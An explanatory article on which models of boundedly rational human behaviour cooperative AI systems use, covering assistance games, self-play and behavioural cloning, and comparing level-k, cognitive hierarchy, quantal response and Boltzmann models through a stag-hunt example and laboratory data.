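# Which models of bounded human rationality should cooperative AI use?

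## Why does a cooperative AI need a model of the person?

A human model gives the probability of each action a person might take in a situation, given what the person wants. Designers of cooperative AI (AI that assists people or works beside them on a shared task) need human models because the right action for the AI usually depends on what the person will do. Some human models come from theories in economics and psychology of how people choose with limited time and attention. Others are statistical models that engineers fit to recordings of people at work.

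In the video game Minecraft, players build things out of blocks. An AI assistant helping a person build a house there can see every block the person places, but it cannot see the plan. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant for this situation. It watches the person mark out the foundation and then digs it out. Later it completes a roof while the person builds another part of the house. It also builds the walls too tall, but after the person breaks one of the surplus blocks, it breaks the others. The plot measures only 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, but there are more than 10^400 possible goals, so the assistant cannot rule out houses one by one.

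The assistant in this scene needs a model of the person for three reasons. First, it needs to predict what the person will do, so that it can do something else if they are about to place the corner block. Second, it needs to infer the person's goal. When the person breaks a block, the assistant can infer something about how high they want the wall only if it has some idea of when people break blocks. Third, it may need a simulated partner for training, because an AI that learns by trial and reward needs far more games than volunteers will play.

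### The assistance game

Researchers describe scenes of this kind as an assistance game, a game in which a person and an AI share one goal that only the person knows at the start. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, gave an early version, and Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, another. The game has these parts:

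- a set of states s, which both parties can see (in Minecraft, the blocks and where the players stand);
- two sets of actions, one for the human (aᴴ) and one for the AI (aᴿ);
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of the next state once both have acted;
- a reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the same number for both parties, which depends on a hidden parameter θ (in Minecraft θ is the blueprint, and a correct block earns +1 and a wrong one −1);
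- a starting distribution over states and values of θ.

Each party has a policy, a rule for choosing actions. The human policy πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) is the human model, and it gives the probability of each human action. The assistant's policy πᴿ(aᴿ | h) depends on the whole history h of states and actions, because the person's past actions are the assistant's only evidence about θ. Together the two policies determine the expected total reward J(πᴴ, πᴿ), usually with later rewards discounted. The best response to a given πᴴ is the assistant policy that maximizes J.

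Fern and colleagues wrote that the human policy "need not be optimal in any sense", but the designer still has to specify one. Once the policy is fixed, the problem is no longer a game, because the person becomes part of the environment. Given the state and θ, πᴴ gives the probability of each action the person might take, and the transition rule gives the probability of each next state. The assistant then faces a single-agent problem in which it cannot observe everything relevant, called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Fern and colleagues describe it as a collection of ordinary worlds, one for each goal. The assistant is in one of these worlds but cannot observe which. They proved that finding the best plan is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even when the world itself is deterministic.

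The human policy matters twice in this problem, since it determines what happens next and also what the assistant learns. After each human action the assistant can revise its belief about the goal by Bayes' rule:

new belief in θ ∝ old belief in θ × πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ)

Suppose the assistant initially thinks a cottage and a tower are equally likely, and the person lays a stone block. If the human model gives that action a probability of 0.6 for someone building a cottage and 0.2 for someone building a tower, the assistant's belief in the cottage rises to 75%. A noisier human model might give 0.45 and 0.35, and then the same action raises that belief only to 56%. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) treats it as a distinctive feature of assistance games that what the robot should conclude from one action depends on the entire human policy, including what the person would have done with other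 goals.

People may also change how they act because a robot is watching. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ. Working alone, a person with θ = 0.52 should make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But suppose the robot assumes people act as if it were not there, and starts out treating every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. When it sees two paperclips, it estimates θ at 0.75 on average and makes 90 more. Those are worth 46.8 to the person, while 50 of each would have been worth 50. The person would have done better by making one of each, giving up 0.04 in value so that the robot would make 50 of each.

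This robot uses inverse reinforcement learning, the standard method of working out a reward from behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that the method is a best response to one human policy, that of an expert acting alone. In the example, a person who understands the robot has a reason to abandon that policy.

An assistant is only as good as its model of how the person behaves. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the assistance game to assistants based on language models, and notes that solving the problem gives optimal help "with respect to the user model". That solution may not help an actual user who behaves differently from the model. This mismatch is called misspecification, and it can do more harm than the assistant does good. In the simulations of *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*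 (2019), a robot assists someone who is still learning by trial which of several options gives the highest reward. The robot usually improves the results when it has the correct human model, but if it assumes the learner already knows the best option and occasionally slips, the results can be worse than with no robot.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proposes an assistant that maximises the influence of the person's actions over what happens next, so it doesn't need to infer the person's goals or model their reward. The method still depends on how the person behaves, because it measures influence over the outcomes that the person's current way of acting tends to produce.

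### Partners who have only met themselves

A human model might seem less necessary as a practice partner, because an AI can train without one through self-play, in which it controls both parties and improves them together. This method has produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) explain why this success does not carry over to cooperation in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. In their competitive example, a program that plans for a perfect opponent picks the branch where it can count on 3 points. The human opponent blunders, and the program gets 7. In their cooperative example, the program picks the branch where a perfect partner would bring the team 8 points. The human partner blunders, and the team gets 1, the worst result available. Unlike an opponent's errors, which help the program, a partner's errors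 hurt both parties, most of all when the plan did not allow for them.

Self-play can also fail when neither player makes a mistake. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two strangers must each pull one of ten levers without talking, and score 1 point if they pull the same one. Agents that train together settle on one lever and score 1 every time, but a pair from another training run may well have settled on a different lever. If one of the ten levers is worth 0.9 points instead of 1, two sensible strangers should both pull it, because it is the only lever that stands out and choosing at random among the other nine would score about 0.11 on average. Self-play never finds this solution, because agents that train together always score more by agreeing on a lever worth 1.

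Zero-shot coordination means working with a partner one has never met or trained with. Hu and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for partners whose designers also prepared them for strangers. The usual obstacle is a convention, which Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents*, define as a regularity that gives an action a meaning beyond its direct effect. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of robots that learn through self-play to swerve left or to swerve right. Robots from separate training runs then crash into each other half the time.

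The same thing happens in richer settings. Researchers test teamwork with simplified versions of Overcooked, a video game about running a kitchen together. *OvercookedV2* (2025) introduced a version in which agents learned to send messages by placing an ingredient on the middle counter. With an unfamiliar partner, they stalled or kept delivering the wrong dish. Carroll and colleagues found that self-play agents moved only clockwise, or only anticlockwise, around a ring-shaped kitchen. People had no such preference, and the agents kept colliding with them until the people gave way.

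### Practice partners made from data, and without it

Hu and colleagues write that if we could accurately predict what people will do, coordinating with them would only require learning a best response to those predictions. The simplest way to get the predictions is behavioural cloning, which trains a model to imitate people's recorded actions. Carroll and colleagues did this for Overcooked, using roughly 16 recorded games between pairs of people for each kitchen. They then trained an AI with the clone as its partner.

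Cross-entropy is the usual training target for a clone and a common score for any human model. It is the average, over all recorded actions, of minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what the person did, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, a model scores 0 on an action it gave a probability of 100%, 0.69 on one it gave 50%, and 4.6 on one it gave 1%. Overcooked has six possible actions, so an uninformed model that gives each the same probability scores 1.79.

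Carroll and colleagues made a second clone from recordings they had held back, and tested their agents with it before bringing in real people. It served as a human proxy, a program that replaces people in an evaluation. Fukushima and Puphal trace the practice to this study, and report that the field increasingly relies on it because testing with people is expensive. But the clones sometimes got stuck, for instance by repeatedly walking into each other, and the researchers had to add a rule that made a stuck clone move at random. Real people also learned during a game, which the proxy did not, and Carroll and colleagues suspect that this is why self-play agents did less badly with people than with the proxy.

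Recent evidence suggests that an AI can learn to cooperate well with people without any human data. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) first trained a group of Overcooked agents by self-play across many computer-generated kitchens. The agents still developed different conventions, with some preferring to move one way and some another in the same situation. The researchers made use of these differences by training a new agent to work with the whole group, including half-trained versions of its members, and to predict the next state of the kitchen as it played. In tests with 73 human participants in two kitchens it had never seen, this agent outscored every rival.

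That challenges the view that a cooperative AI needs a theory of people, or recordings of them. However, none of the rival agents in the human trial had trained with a clone of human players, so the trial did not test whether human data would have helped. The agent also seems to have learned a model of its partners anyway, since it predicted human players' movements better than chance.

In open-ended conversation, how closely the practice partner resembles people does seem to matter. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) trained copies of one small language-model assistant and varied only the simulated user they practised with. One simulated user was a language model told to play a user. Another was the same model after further training on messages from real users. In a study with 283 people, the assistant that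 had practised with the role-player beat the original, untrained assistant 50.6% of the time, which is about chance. The one that had practised with the imitator of real users won 58.1% of the time. The first assistant's reward had risen with practice, but only in conversations with the role-player. The assistants had only 3 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, so the size of the gap may not hold for larger ones.

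### Two ways to fall short

Recordings are scarce for most tasks, and a clone has little basis for predicting what people will do in situations nobody recorded. Theories of bounded rationality, which describe how people choose with limited time, information and ability to calculate, can make predictions there too. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, find two ideas common to the main theories. The first is "limited iterative strategic thinking", meaning that people reason through only a few steps of what the other party will do, what that party expects them to do, and so on. For example, a cook may head for the plates without considering that the AI is about to do the same. Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models describe this limit.

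The second idea is "cost-proportional errors". People choose with some randomness, and they make minor mistakes more often than serious ones. The cook may well take a route to the stove that is one step too long, but will rarely throw away a finished soup. Quantal response and its AI counterpart, noisy (Boltzmann) rationality, describe this pattern. After comparing models on ten sets of experimental data, Wright and Leyton-Brown concluded that the two ideas appear to capture independent phenomena, so a model of one cannot replace a model of the other. Neither idea explains the mistakes of a person who is still learning, or who makes the same mistake every time for a reason other than stopping too early in reasoning about a partner.

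Which of these models is best depends on what it is used for. A model could predict a builder rather well just by giving walking a high probability, because builders spend much of their time walking. But if it gives the same probabilities whatever the house, every θ gets the same factor in Bayes' rule, and the assistant learns nothing about the goal. A model that predicts well may also be a poor practice partner. Cross-entropy checks one action at a time, in situations that real people reached, while a practice partner has to keep going for hundreds of steps, and its small errors accumulate until it reaches situations that no person was ever in. A poor predictor may still be useful in training. Carroll and colleagues suggest training an AI with a set of human models, none of which would have to be accurate so long as together they covered the range of things people do. Laidlaw and colleagues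 measured prediction and training value separately for the Minecraft assistant, and found that plain clones had the lowest cross-entropy but clones with an added planning step produced the better assistants.

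## What does each model say a person will do?

Level-k, cognitive hierarchy, quantal response and Boltzmann rationality make different assumptions about what a person believes about the other party and how reliably the person picks the best action given that belief. A small game shows how much their predictions can differ.

The game is a stag hunt. A person and an AI each choose whether to hunt stag or hare, without seeing the other's choice. If both hunt stag, they get 4 points each. Anyone who hunts stag alone gets 0, and anyone who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does.

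If the person thinks the AI will hunt stag with probability q, hunting stag is worth 4q to them on average. Hunting hare is worth 3, so stag is the better choice only when q is above 75%. Standard game theory predicts a Nash equilibrium, where each party's behaviour is a best response to the other's. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria, so the theory doesn't determine what this person will do.

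### Level-k reasoning

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) asked groups of 15 to 18 people to pick a number between 0 and 100. In some sessions the winner was whoever came closest to two thirds of the group's average. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0, since at any higher average someone could do better by going lower than the others. Nagel proposed that people reason only part of the way to 0. Someone who does not think about the others picks 50, either because random choices average 50 or because the number stands out. Someone who expects the others to do that picks two thirds of 50, about 33. Someone who expects 33 picks 22, and after n steps the choice is 50 × (2/3)ⁿ. In sessions where the target was a half or two thirds of the average, almost half of the choices were close to step 1 or step 2.

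Other economists extended the idea to games of every kind. *Minicourse on "Level-k Thinking"*, a set of lecture slides, traces the line from Nagel through Stahl and Wilson (1995) to Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006). In the general model each person has a level k. A level-0 person does not reason about others, and modellers usually assume that this person picks every action with equal probability. Above level 0 the rule is:

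level-k action = best response to what level k−1 does

Wright and Leyton-Brown tested a version with levels 0, 1 and 2, in which a person above level 0 misses the best response with probability ε₁ or ε₂, depending on their level. The prediction for someone of unknown level is a weighted average:

P(a) = α₀π₀(a) + α₁π₁(a) + α₂π₂(a)

Here αₖ is the share of people at level k, and πₖ(a) is the probability that a level-k person takes action a. The three shares add up to 1, so the model has four parameters to fit: two shares and two error rates. A level-2 person in this model does not expect level-1 people to make errors. The treatment of errors is also crude, because a person who misses the best response is as likely to choose a disastrous action as one slightly worse than the best.

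In the stag hunt, a level-1 person expects the AI to choose at random. Hunting stag is then worth 4 × 0.5 = 2 on average, which is less than the 3 from hunting hare, so this person hunts hare. A level-2 person expects the AI to hunt hare and so hunts hare too, as does everyone at a higher level. If we leave out the error rates, the predicted share hunting stag is 0% at every level above 0.

If a human model gives an action zero probability under some goal and the person then takes that action, an assistant using Bayes' rule will reduce its belief in that goal to zero, and no later evidence can raise it again. The error rates prevent this by keeping that probability above zero.

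### Cognitive hierarchy

Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, changed what people believe about each other. In their model a level-k person expects to meet a mixture of all the lower levels, and not just people one level down. They assume that people are overconfident, so that nobody allows for others who think as many steps as they do, or more. But people do know how common the lower levels are relative to one another. If f(h) is the true share of people at level h, a level-k person believes the share is:

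gₖ(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k−1)], for h below k

The person then best responds to that mixture. For the shares themselves Camerer and colleagues chose a Poisson distribution:

f(k) = e^(−τ) τᵏ / k!

The cognitive hierarchy model has one parameter, τ, which is the average number of steps people think. The model uses a Poisson distribution because it assumes that each further step is harder than the last, so that the ratio of level-k people to level-(k−1) people shrinks in proportion to 1/k. With τ = 1.5, the value Camerer and colleagues suggested for new games, 22% of people are at level 0, 33% at level 1, 25% at level 2, 13% at level 3 and 7% at higher levels.

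The guessing game shows the difference from level-k. With τ = 1.5, a level-2 person believes that 40% of the others are at level 0 and pick 50 on average, while 60% are at level 1 and pick 33. The person therefore expects an average of 40 and picks 27, compared with 22 under the level-k rule. As k rises, beliefs in a cognitive hierarchy get closer to the truth, while beliefs in level-k get further from it, because a level-6 person thinks that everyone else is at level 5, where there is hardly anyone. Camerer and colleagues point to a game in which many firms decide at once whether to enter a market with limited room. Under the level-k rule, successive levels alternate between entering and staying out.

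No such difference appears in the stag hunt. A level-1 person hunts hare, as before. A level-2 person thinks there is a 40% chance that the AI is at level 0, which makes the chance of its hunting stag 20% and the value of stag 0.8. Higher levels find stag even less attractive. The only stag hunters are therefore half of the level-0 people:

½ × e^(−1.5) = ½ × 0.223 = 11%

A level-k population with the same share of level-0 people would also give 11%. The gap between 0% and 11% comes entirely from these people, who do not think about the AI at all, and not from the others' more refined beliefs.

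The model predicts that adding hunters can make people less likely to hunt stag, which Camerer and colleagues show with their own version of the stag hunt. Suppose a hare were worth only 1.5 in the payoffs used here. With one partner, a level-1 person would hunt stag, which is worth 2 on average. With two partners who both have to join in, the chance that they do so by choosing at random is one in four, so stag is worth 1 on average and the person would hunt hare. Adding the third hunter would cut the predicted share of stag hunters from 89% to 11%. Larger groups also end up with the safe but inferior outcome more often in experiments.

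### The choice of level 0

Both models require an assumption about what level-0 people do, and neither provides a basis for choosing one. Camerer and colleagues call the equal-probability assumption a placeholder. It is convenient for statisticians because level-0 people then have some chance of taking any action, so no choice in the data has a predicted probability of zero.

In *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games*, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) argue that the assumption that level-0 players choose uniformly at random is implausible in most games. Even a person who ignores everyone else would be unlikely to pick an action that always has a low payoff. An error in the level-0 model also affects every higher level, because level 1 responds to level 0 and the higher levels build on that response. Wright and Leyton-Brown looked for better starting points among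 simple rules that require no view of what other people are trying to achieve. For example, a pessimist chooses the action with the least bad worst outcome, while an optimist chooses the action that could give the highest payoff.

In the stag hunt, the pessimist hunts hare, which guarantees 3 points, and the optimist hunts stag, which might bring 4. Someone who looks for the highest total also hunts stag, because the pair can then get 8 points. If level-0 people hunt stag more than 75% of the time, stag is the best response for level 1 and every level above. At that threshold, the level-k prediction of how often people who reason about the AI will hunt stag jumps from 0% to 100%, although the payoffs and the reasoning rule stay the same.

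Experience may provide a better starting point. Nagel's groups played four rounds, and from the second round on, Nagel treated the previous round's average, rather than 50, as the natural starting point for reasoning. Similarly, a person who has hunted with this AI before might start from what it did last time.

### Quantal response

Quantal response rests on the idea that people make an error less often the more they lose by it. This idea came from psychologists who asked people to judge which of two lights or sounds was stronger. People's answers were inconsistent when the two were close in strength, and much less so when they were far apart. *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) explains that the simplest rule is that of the psychologist Duncan Luce (1959), in which the probability of choosing an option is its strength divided by the sum of all the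 options' strengths.

With payoffs in place of strengths, someone who values stag at 2 and hare at 3 would hunt stag 2/5 of the time, or 40%. This rule breaks down when payoffs are negative. It also reacts to things that should not matter. If both hunters receive 10 points just for turning up, the probability becomes 12/25, or 48%, though the choice between stag and hare is the same as before. Exponentials remove both problems:

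P(a) = exp(β·u(a)) / Σ exp(β·u(a′))

The sum runs over all available actions a′, and u(a) is the payoff the person expects from action a, given a belief about the other party. This is the logit or softmax formula. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the choice approaches a best response. With two actions, only the difference in their payoffs counts:

P(stag) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·[u(stag) − u(hare)]))

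One way to derive the logit formula, used by Goeree and colleagues, is to assume that a person always picks the action that looks best but sees each payoff with a random disturbance added. If the disturbances are independent and follow the extreme-value distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, this assumption gives exactly the logit formula. The disturbance may be a lapse of attention or something the person cares about that the researcher cannot see.

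Evans and Prokopenko (2021), in *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency*, start from the cost of thinking. Their decision-maker has a default habit, p(a), and pays a price in information for departing from it. The best compromise between payoff and price is:

P(a) ∝ p(a) × exp(β·u(a))

On this reading, β measures how much thought a person can put into a choice, and the usual logit formula assumes that habit favours no action. For example, if someone thinks the AI will choose at random, stag is worth 2 to them and hare 3. With β = 2 and no habit, they choose stag with probability e⁴/(e⁴ + e⁶) = 54.6/458, or 12%. If they are used to hunting stag 90% of the time, the probability rises to 55%.

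The 12% belongs to a quantal level-1 person, who has the same belief as an ordinary level-1 person but responds to it with noise.

The parameter β can be interpreted only together with the units of the payoffs, because the formula uses only the product of β and the payoffs. If we score the same hunt as 8, 0 and 6 points and leave β at 2, the quantal level-1 share drops from 12% to 1.8%. For this reason, Wright and Leyton-Brown converted the payoffs in all ten of their datasets to cents before fitting one β to them. The basic forms of level-k and cognitive hierarchy do not have this problem, because doubling every payoff does not change which response is best.

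The dependence on scale makes sense if people take more care when more is at stake. But a careful person with little at stake and a careless person with a lot at stake can then behave identically, which makes β hard to estimate from behaviour. When payoffs vary greatly within one game, Goeree and colleagues sometimes raise payoffs to the power β instead of using exponentials. That version depends on the ratios between payoffs, so doubling them all has no effect, but like Luce's original rule it cannot handle negative payoffs.

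### Quantal response equilibrium

The logit formula takes the person's belief about the other party as given. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) added the requirement that this belief be correct. In a quantal response equilibrium, everyone responds quantally to what the others actually do, including their errors. Camerer and colleagues describe this as the opposite of their cognitive hierarchy, because it keeps correct beliefs but gives up best responses. In a cognitive hierarchy, everyone above level 0 best-responds to beliefs that need not be correct.

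Suppose the person and the AI are equally noisy, and each hunts stag with probability p. Stag is then worth 4p to either of them, and p has to satisfy:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·[4p − 3]))

Because p is on both sides of the equation, we have to search for the solution, for example by starting from a guess and feeding the result back in. At β = 2, a first guess of 50% gives 12%, which gives 0.64%, then 0.26%, and eventually settles at 0.25%. Each party knows that the other is wary of hunting stag, which makes it warier still. The quantal level-1 person was just as noisy, so the whole fall from 12% to 0.25% is due to the change in belief.

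McKelvey and Palfrey proved that such an equilibrium always exists, but there may be several. This stag hunt has one equilibrium up to a β of about 3.6 and three beyond that. At β = 4, the probability of hunting stag can be 97%, 87%, or about 6 in a million. Goeree and colleagues find the same pattern in a similar game where two players choose high or low effort, and explain why the middle equilibrium is unlikely to last. If slightly more people than predicted hunt stag, stag becomes more attractive, and even more people hunt it.

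Researchers usually choose between the solutions by starting at β = 0, where everyone acts at random, and following the solution continuously as β rises. Turocy (2005) shows in *A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence* that this path leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium in two-player games with two actions and two equilibria like these. In a symmetric game like this one, that is the equilibrium where each player takes the action that does best against a partner who acts at random, so here both hunt hare. The rule is convenient for researchers who need a unique prediction, but it isn't evidence about a particular pair, who may have hunted stag together for years.

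Another complaint is that the theory can explain too much. In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved that the theory's general form can fit any behaviour in any game of this type. Goeree and colleagues reply that this flexibility comes from letting the disturbances differ systematically between actions, or depend on one another. Almost all applications assume that the disturbances are independent and identically distributed, which means that the action with the higher expected payoff must also be the more common one. In the stag hunt, this rules out any equilibrium in which between 50% and 75% of people hunt stag, because hare would then have the higher expected payoff and most people should be hunting hare. An experiment that consistently found 60% hunting stag would therefore count against this version of the theory, whatever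 the value of β.

### Limited steps and noise together

A person can both think only a few steps ahead and make errors. Stahl and Wilson proposed a model of such people in 1994, which Wright and Leyton-Brown call quantal level-k. Level-1 people respond quantally to level 0, and level-2 people respond quantally to what they think the lower levels do. Unlike the level-2 people described earlier, they expect others to make errors, though they may misjudge how many. The model has five parameters: two shares of the population, a β for each of the two upper levels, and the β that level-2 people attribute to others. If every β is 2, a level-2 person hunts stag 0.64% of the time. The second step in the search for the quantal response equilibrium gave the same number, and higher levels would likewise approach 0.25%.

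Quantal cognitive hierarchy makes the same change to the model of Camerer and colleagues:

πₖ = quantal response, with parameter β, to the mixture of levels 0 to k−1

The model has only two parameters, τ and β, though Wright and Leyton-Brown also use a version with a third that allows for extra level-0 people. With τ = 1.5 and β = 2, the share hunting stag is 50% at level 0, 12% at level 1, 2% at level 2 and about 1% at higher levels. Weighting each level by its share of the population gives 16% overall.

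With these hybrids, the theories begin to overlap. Goeree and Holt's noisy introspection model has no fixed number of reasoning steps. Instead, each further layer of "what do they think I think" is noisier than the one before, until it is no better than a random guess. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2009) showed in *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies* that the cognitive hierarchy is a special case of a modified quantal response equilibrium in which people systematically underestimate how sharply others respond to payoffs.

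### Boltzmann rationality

AI researchers mostly use the logit formula for a single decision-maker, under the name of noisy or Boltzmann rationality. (In physics, Boltzmann's formula gives the probability that a system is in a state with a certain energy.) The person has a goal θ and is in a state s, and the formula supplies the human policy that an assistance game requires:

πᴴ(a | s, θ) = exp(β·Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s, a′; θ))

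Q(s, a; θ) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a, usually assuming they act optimally from then on. If we write u(a) for Q, the formula is quantal response. Unlike the equilibrium version, it puts no condition on beliefs about another player, and none is needed when the person works alone. When an AI is also acting, the value of the person's action depends on what the AI does next, so the designer has to decide what the person expects the AI to do. The formula can be applied whether or not that expectation is correct.

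The formula can also apply to a whole trajectory ξ, a complete sequence of states and actions, as in a method for learning rewards from behaviour that Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008:

P(ξ | θ) ∝ exp(β·R(ξ; θ))

R(ξ; θ) is the total reward along the trajectory. (In a more recent variant, the person chooses an entire policy.) Choosing among trajectories can give different predictions from choosing one action at a time. For example, a cook might have two doors out of a room, with one route to the stove behind the left door and two behind the right, all equally good. A cook who is Boltzmann-rational over actions sees two doors of equal value and takes each half the time. One who is Boltzmann-rational over trajectories takes each route a third of the time, and so goes through the right door two times out of three. The difference arises because, in Evans and Prokopenko's formula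 for sequences of choices, the probability of an early action includes a factor that adds up all the ways of continuing after it. The trajectory version therefore predicts that people will tend to favour actions that leave many good options open, even if none of those options is better than the alternatives.

A stag hunt lasts only one move, so the two versions make the same prediction. If the person knows that the AI will hunt stag, then stag is worth 4 to the person and hare is worth 3. At β = 2, the probability that the person hunts stag is e⁸/(e⁸ + e⁶) = 2981/3384, or 88%.

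### The AI's choice

The AI's payoff from hunting stag is 4 points times the probability that the person hunts it too.

| Human model | What the person expects of the AI | Person hunts stag | Value of stag to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level-1 | a random choice | 0% | 0 |
| Cognitive hierarchy, τ = 1.5 | fewer steps of reasoning than their own (level 0 expects nothing) | 11% | 0.45 |
| Quantal level-1, β = 2 | a random choice | 12% | 0.48 |
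| Quantal cognitive hierarchy, τ = 1.5, β = 2 | as in the cognitive hierarchy, but with errors | 16% | 0.64 |
| Quantal response equilibrium, β = 2 | what an equally noisy AI would really do | 0.25% | 0.01 |
| Boltzmann, β = 2 | stag, for certain | 88% | 3.5 |

Hunting hare earns the AI 3 points in every row, so it should hunt stag with the Boltzmann person, in the last row, and hare with all the others. An AI that cared about the pair's total should make the same choices. With the Boltzmann person, the pair earns 7.4 points on average if the AI hunts stag and 3.4 if it hunts hare. With the quantal level-1 person, the pair earns 3.6 on average if the AI hunts stag and 5.6 if it hunts hare.

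The quantal level-1 person and the Boltzmann person have the same payoffs, the same β and the same formula, and differ only in what they believe about the AI. As β goes from zero to infinity, the share hunting stag rises from 50% to 100% among people who are sure the AI will hunt stag, but falls from 50% to 0% among people who think it chooses at random. A designer who assumes the wrong belief for people can't correct the error by tuning β to fit the data, and will at best conclude that people act at random.

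Hunting stag is the AI's better choice only if the person hunts stag more than 75% of the time. Even when the person is certain that the AI will hunt stag, their choices are too noisy to reach that rate unless β is above 1.1. A little doubt can also keep them below 75%, which at β = 2 happens once they put the chance of the AI hunting stag below about 89%.

The 0.25% in the table assumes an AI as noisy as the person. If the AI always makes its best response instead, either expectation can be self-fulfilling, even at β = 2. If the person expects the AI to hunt stag, they hunt stag 88% of the time, so the AI's best choice is stag. If they expect it to hunt hare, they hunt stag 0.25% of the time, so its best choice is hare. The payoffs and β are the same in both cases, so the AI can't use them alone to decide which animal to hunt. It would have to learn what the person expects, perhaps from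 earlier hunts, or it could set off after the stag where the person can see it, giving them a reason to follow.

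## Which model predicts people best in laboratory games?

In the stag hunt, the models' predictions for the share of people who hunt stag range from 0% to 88%. Economists have recorded the choices of thousands of people playing small games for real money, so we can check the models against choices that weren't used to build them.

### Spikes in the guessing game

The most visible sign that people reason in steps comes from the guessing game. Nagel had 67 people try to guess two thirds of the average guess. Their first guesses averaged 36.73, and nobody picked the equilibrium of 0. Many guesses fell near 33 and 22, the numbers reached by one and two steps of reasoning from 50.

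The clusters moved when Nagel changed the target, which suggests that people did not choose these numbers just because they liked them. When the target was half the average, guesses clustered around 25 and 12.5, the results of one and two steps of reasoning. When it was four thirds of the average, most guesses were above 50. In every version, only 6 to 10% of people reasoned three or more steps.

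The winning number was about 24.5, two thirds of the average guess of 36.73, so people who stopped after two steps and guessed near 22 came closer to winning than they would have by choosing the equilibrium. A person's level therefore reflects what they expect of others as well as how far they can reason, and we can't separate the two from a single guess.

The pattern also holds outside the laboratory. In 1997 the Financial Times, the Spanish business daily Expansión and the German science magazine Spektrum der Wissenschaft each ran the contest for their readers, who had a week or two to think and could win prizes such as return flights to New York. *One, Two, (Three), Infinity* (Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues, 1999) analysed the roughly 7,900 entries. The averages, between 19 and 25, were lower than among Nagel's students, but the most popular numbers were again 33 and 22, this time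 along with the equilibrium. In the readers' comments, the researchers found nobody who had stopped at exactly four steps. People seem either to stop early or to see where the argument is going and follow it to the end. The winning numbers were between 13 and 17, so readers who followed the argument to the end lost.

Quantal response alone cannot easily produce these spikes. A guess of 28 has about the same chance of winning as a guess of 33, so a model in which the probability of an error depends only on how much it lowers the player's expected payoff would give the two guesses similar probabilities and predict a smooth distribution.

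Nagel's players did not reason more deeply with practice. Their guesses fell towards 0 over four rounds, but the most common depth of reasoning, measured from the previous round's average, stayed at two steps. A cruder rule described the changes better. Players who had cut their guess too little relative to the last average cut it more the next time, and those who had cut it too much cut it less. About 73% of the adjustments followed this rule.

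The guessing game is an unusually favorable test of level-k, however, because each step of reasoning leads to a different number. In the stag hunt, every level above 0 hunts hare, so choices cannot show how many steps a person took. Even in Nagel's data, about half of the guesses were close to neither the step 1 number nor the step 2 number. Researchers have to test the theory on many different games to find out whether it works in general.

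### Ten datasets and a test on unseen games

Wright and Leyton-Brown pooled data from ten published studies, covering 13,863 choices in 142 two-player games. Most of the games gave each player three actions. The researchers divided the games into ten parts, fitted each model to nine of them and scored it on the tenth. They did this for each part in turn, and repeated the procedure ten times with new divisions.

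A model's rank on the games used to fit it matched its rank on unseen games only 45% of the time. One model with eight parameters ranked fifth on the fitting games but fourteenth on the unseen ones, because it had learned quirks of particular games.

Wright and Leyton-Brown had to modify Nash equilibrium before they could compare it with the other models. In 82% of the games, some people took actions that no Nash equilibrium allows, so the unmodified theory assigns the data zero probability. They gave each player some chance of choosing at random instead, and the value that fitted best was well over half. Because the theory fits only if people ignore it most of the time, it isn't much use for prediction, though it did reasonably well in one dataset whose participants were senior finance and accounting students.

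Among the behavioural theories, quantal level-k, which combines noise with limited steps of reasoning, predicted best overall, although some other model did significantly better in four of the ten source datasets. Quantal response equilibrium and noisy introspection, which both assume that people make an error less often the more payoff it loses them, predicted better than level-k and cognitive hierarchy on five datasets and worse on five others, including the pooled data.

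The scores compare each model with random guessing. A score of 100 means the model gave the unseen choices a probability 10¹⁰⁰ times as high as random guessing did.

| Model | Parameters | Score on the pooled data |
|---|---|---|
| Quantal response with levels 0 and 1 only | 2 | 87.4 |
| Cognitive hierarchy | 1 | about 90 |
| Quantal level-k (levels 0 to 2) | 5 | 108.7 |
| Quantal cognitive hierarchy with Poisson levels | 2 | 110.5 |
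| Highest-scoring variant of quantal level-k (levels 0 to 3) | 7 | 113.5 |

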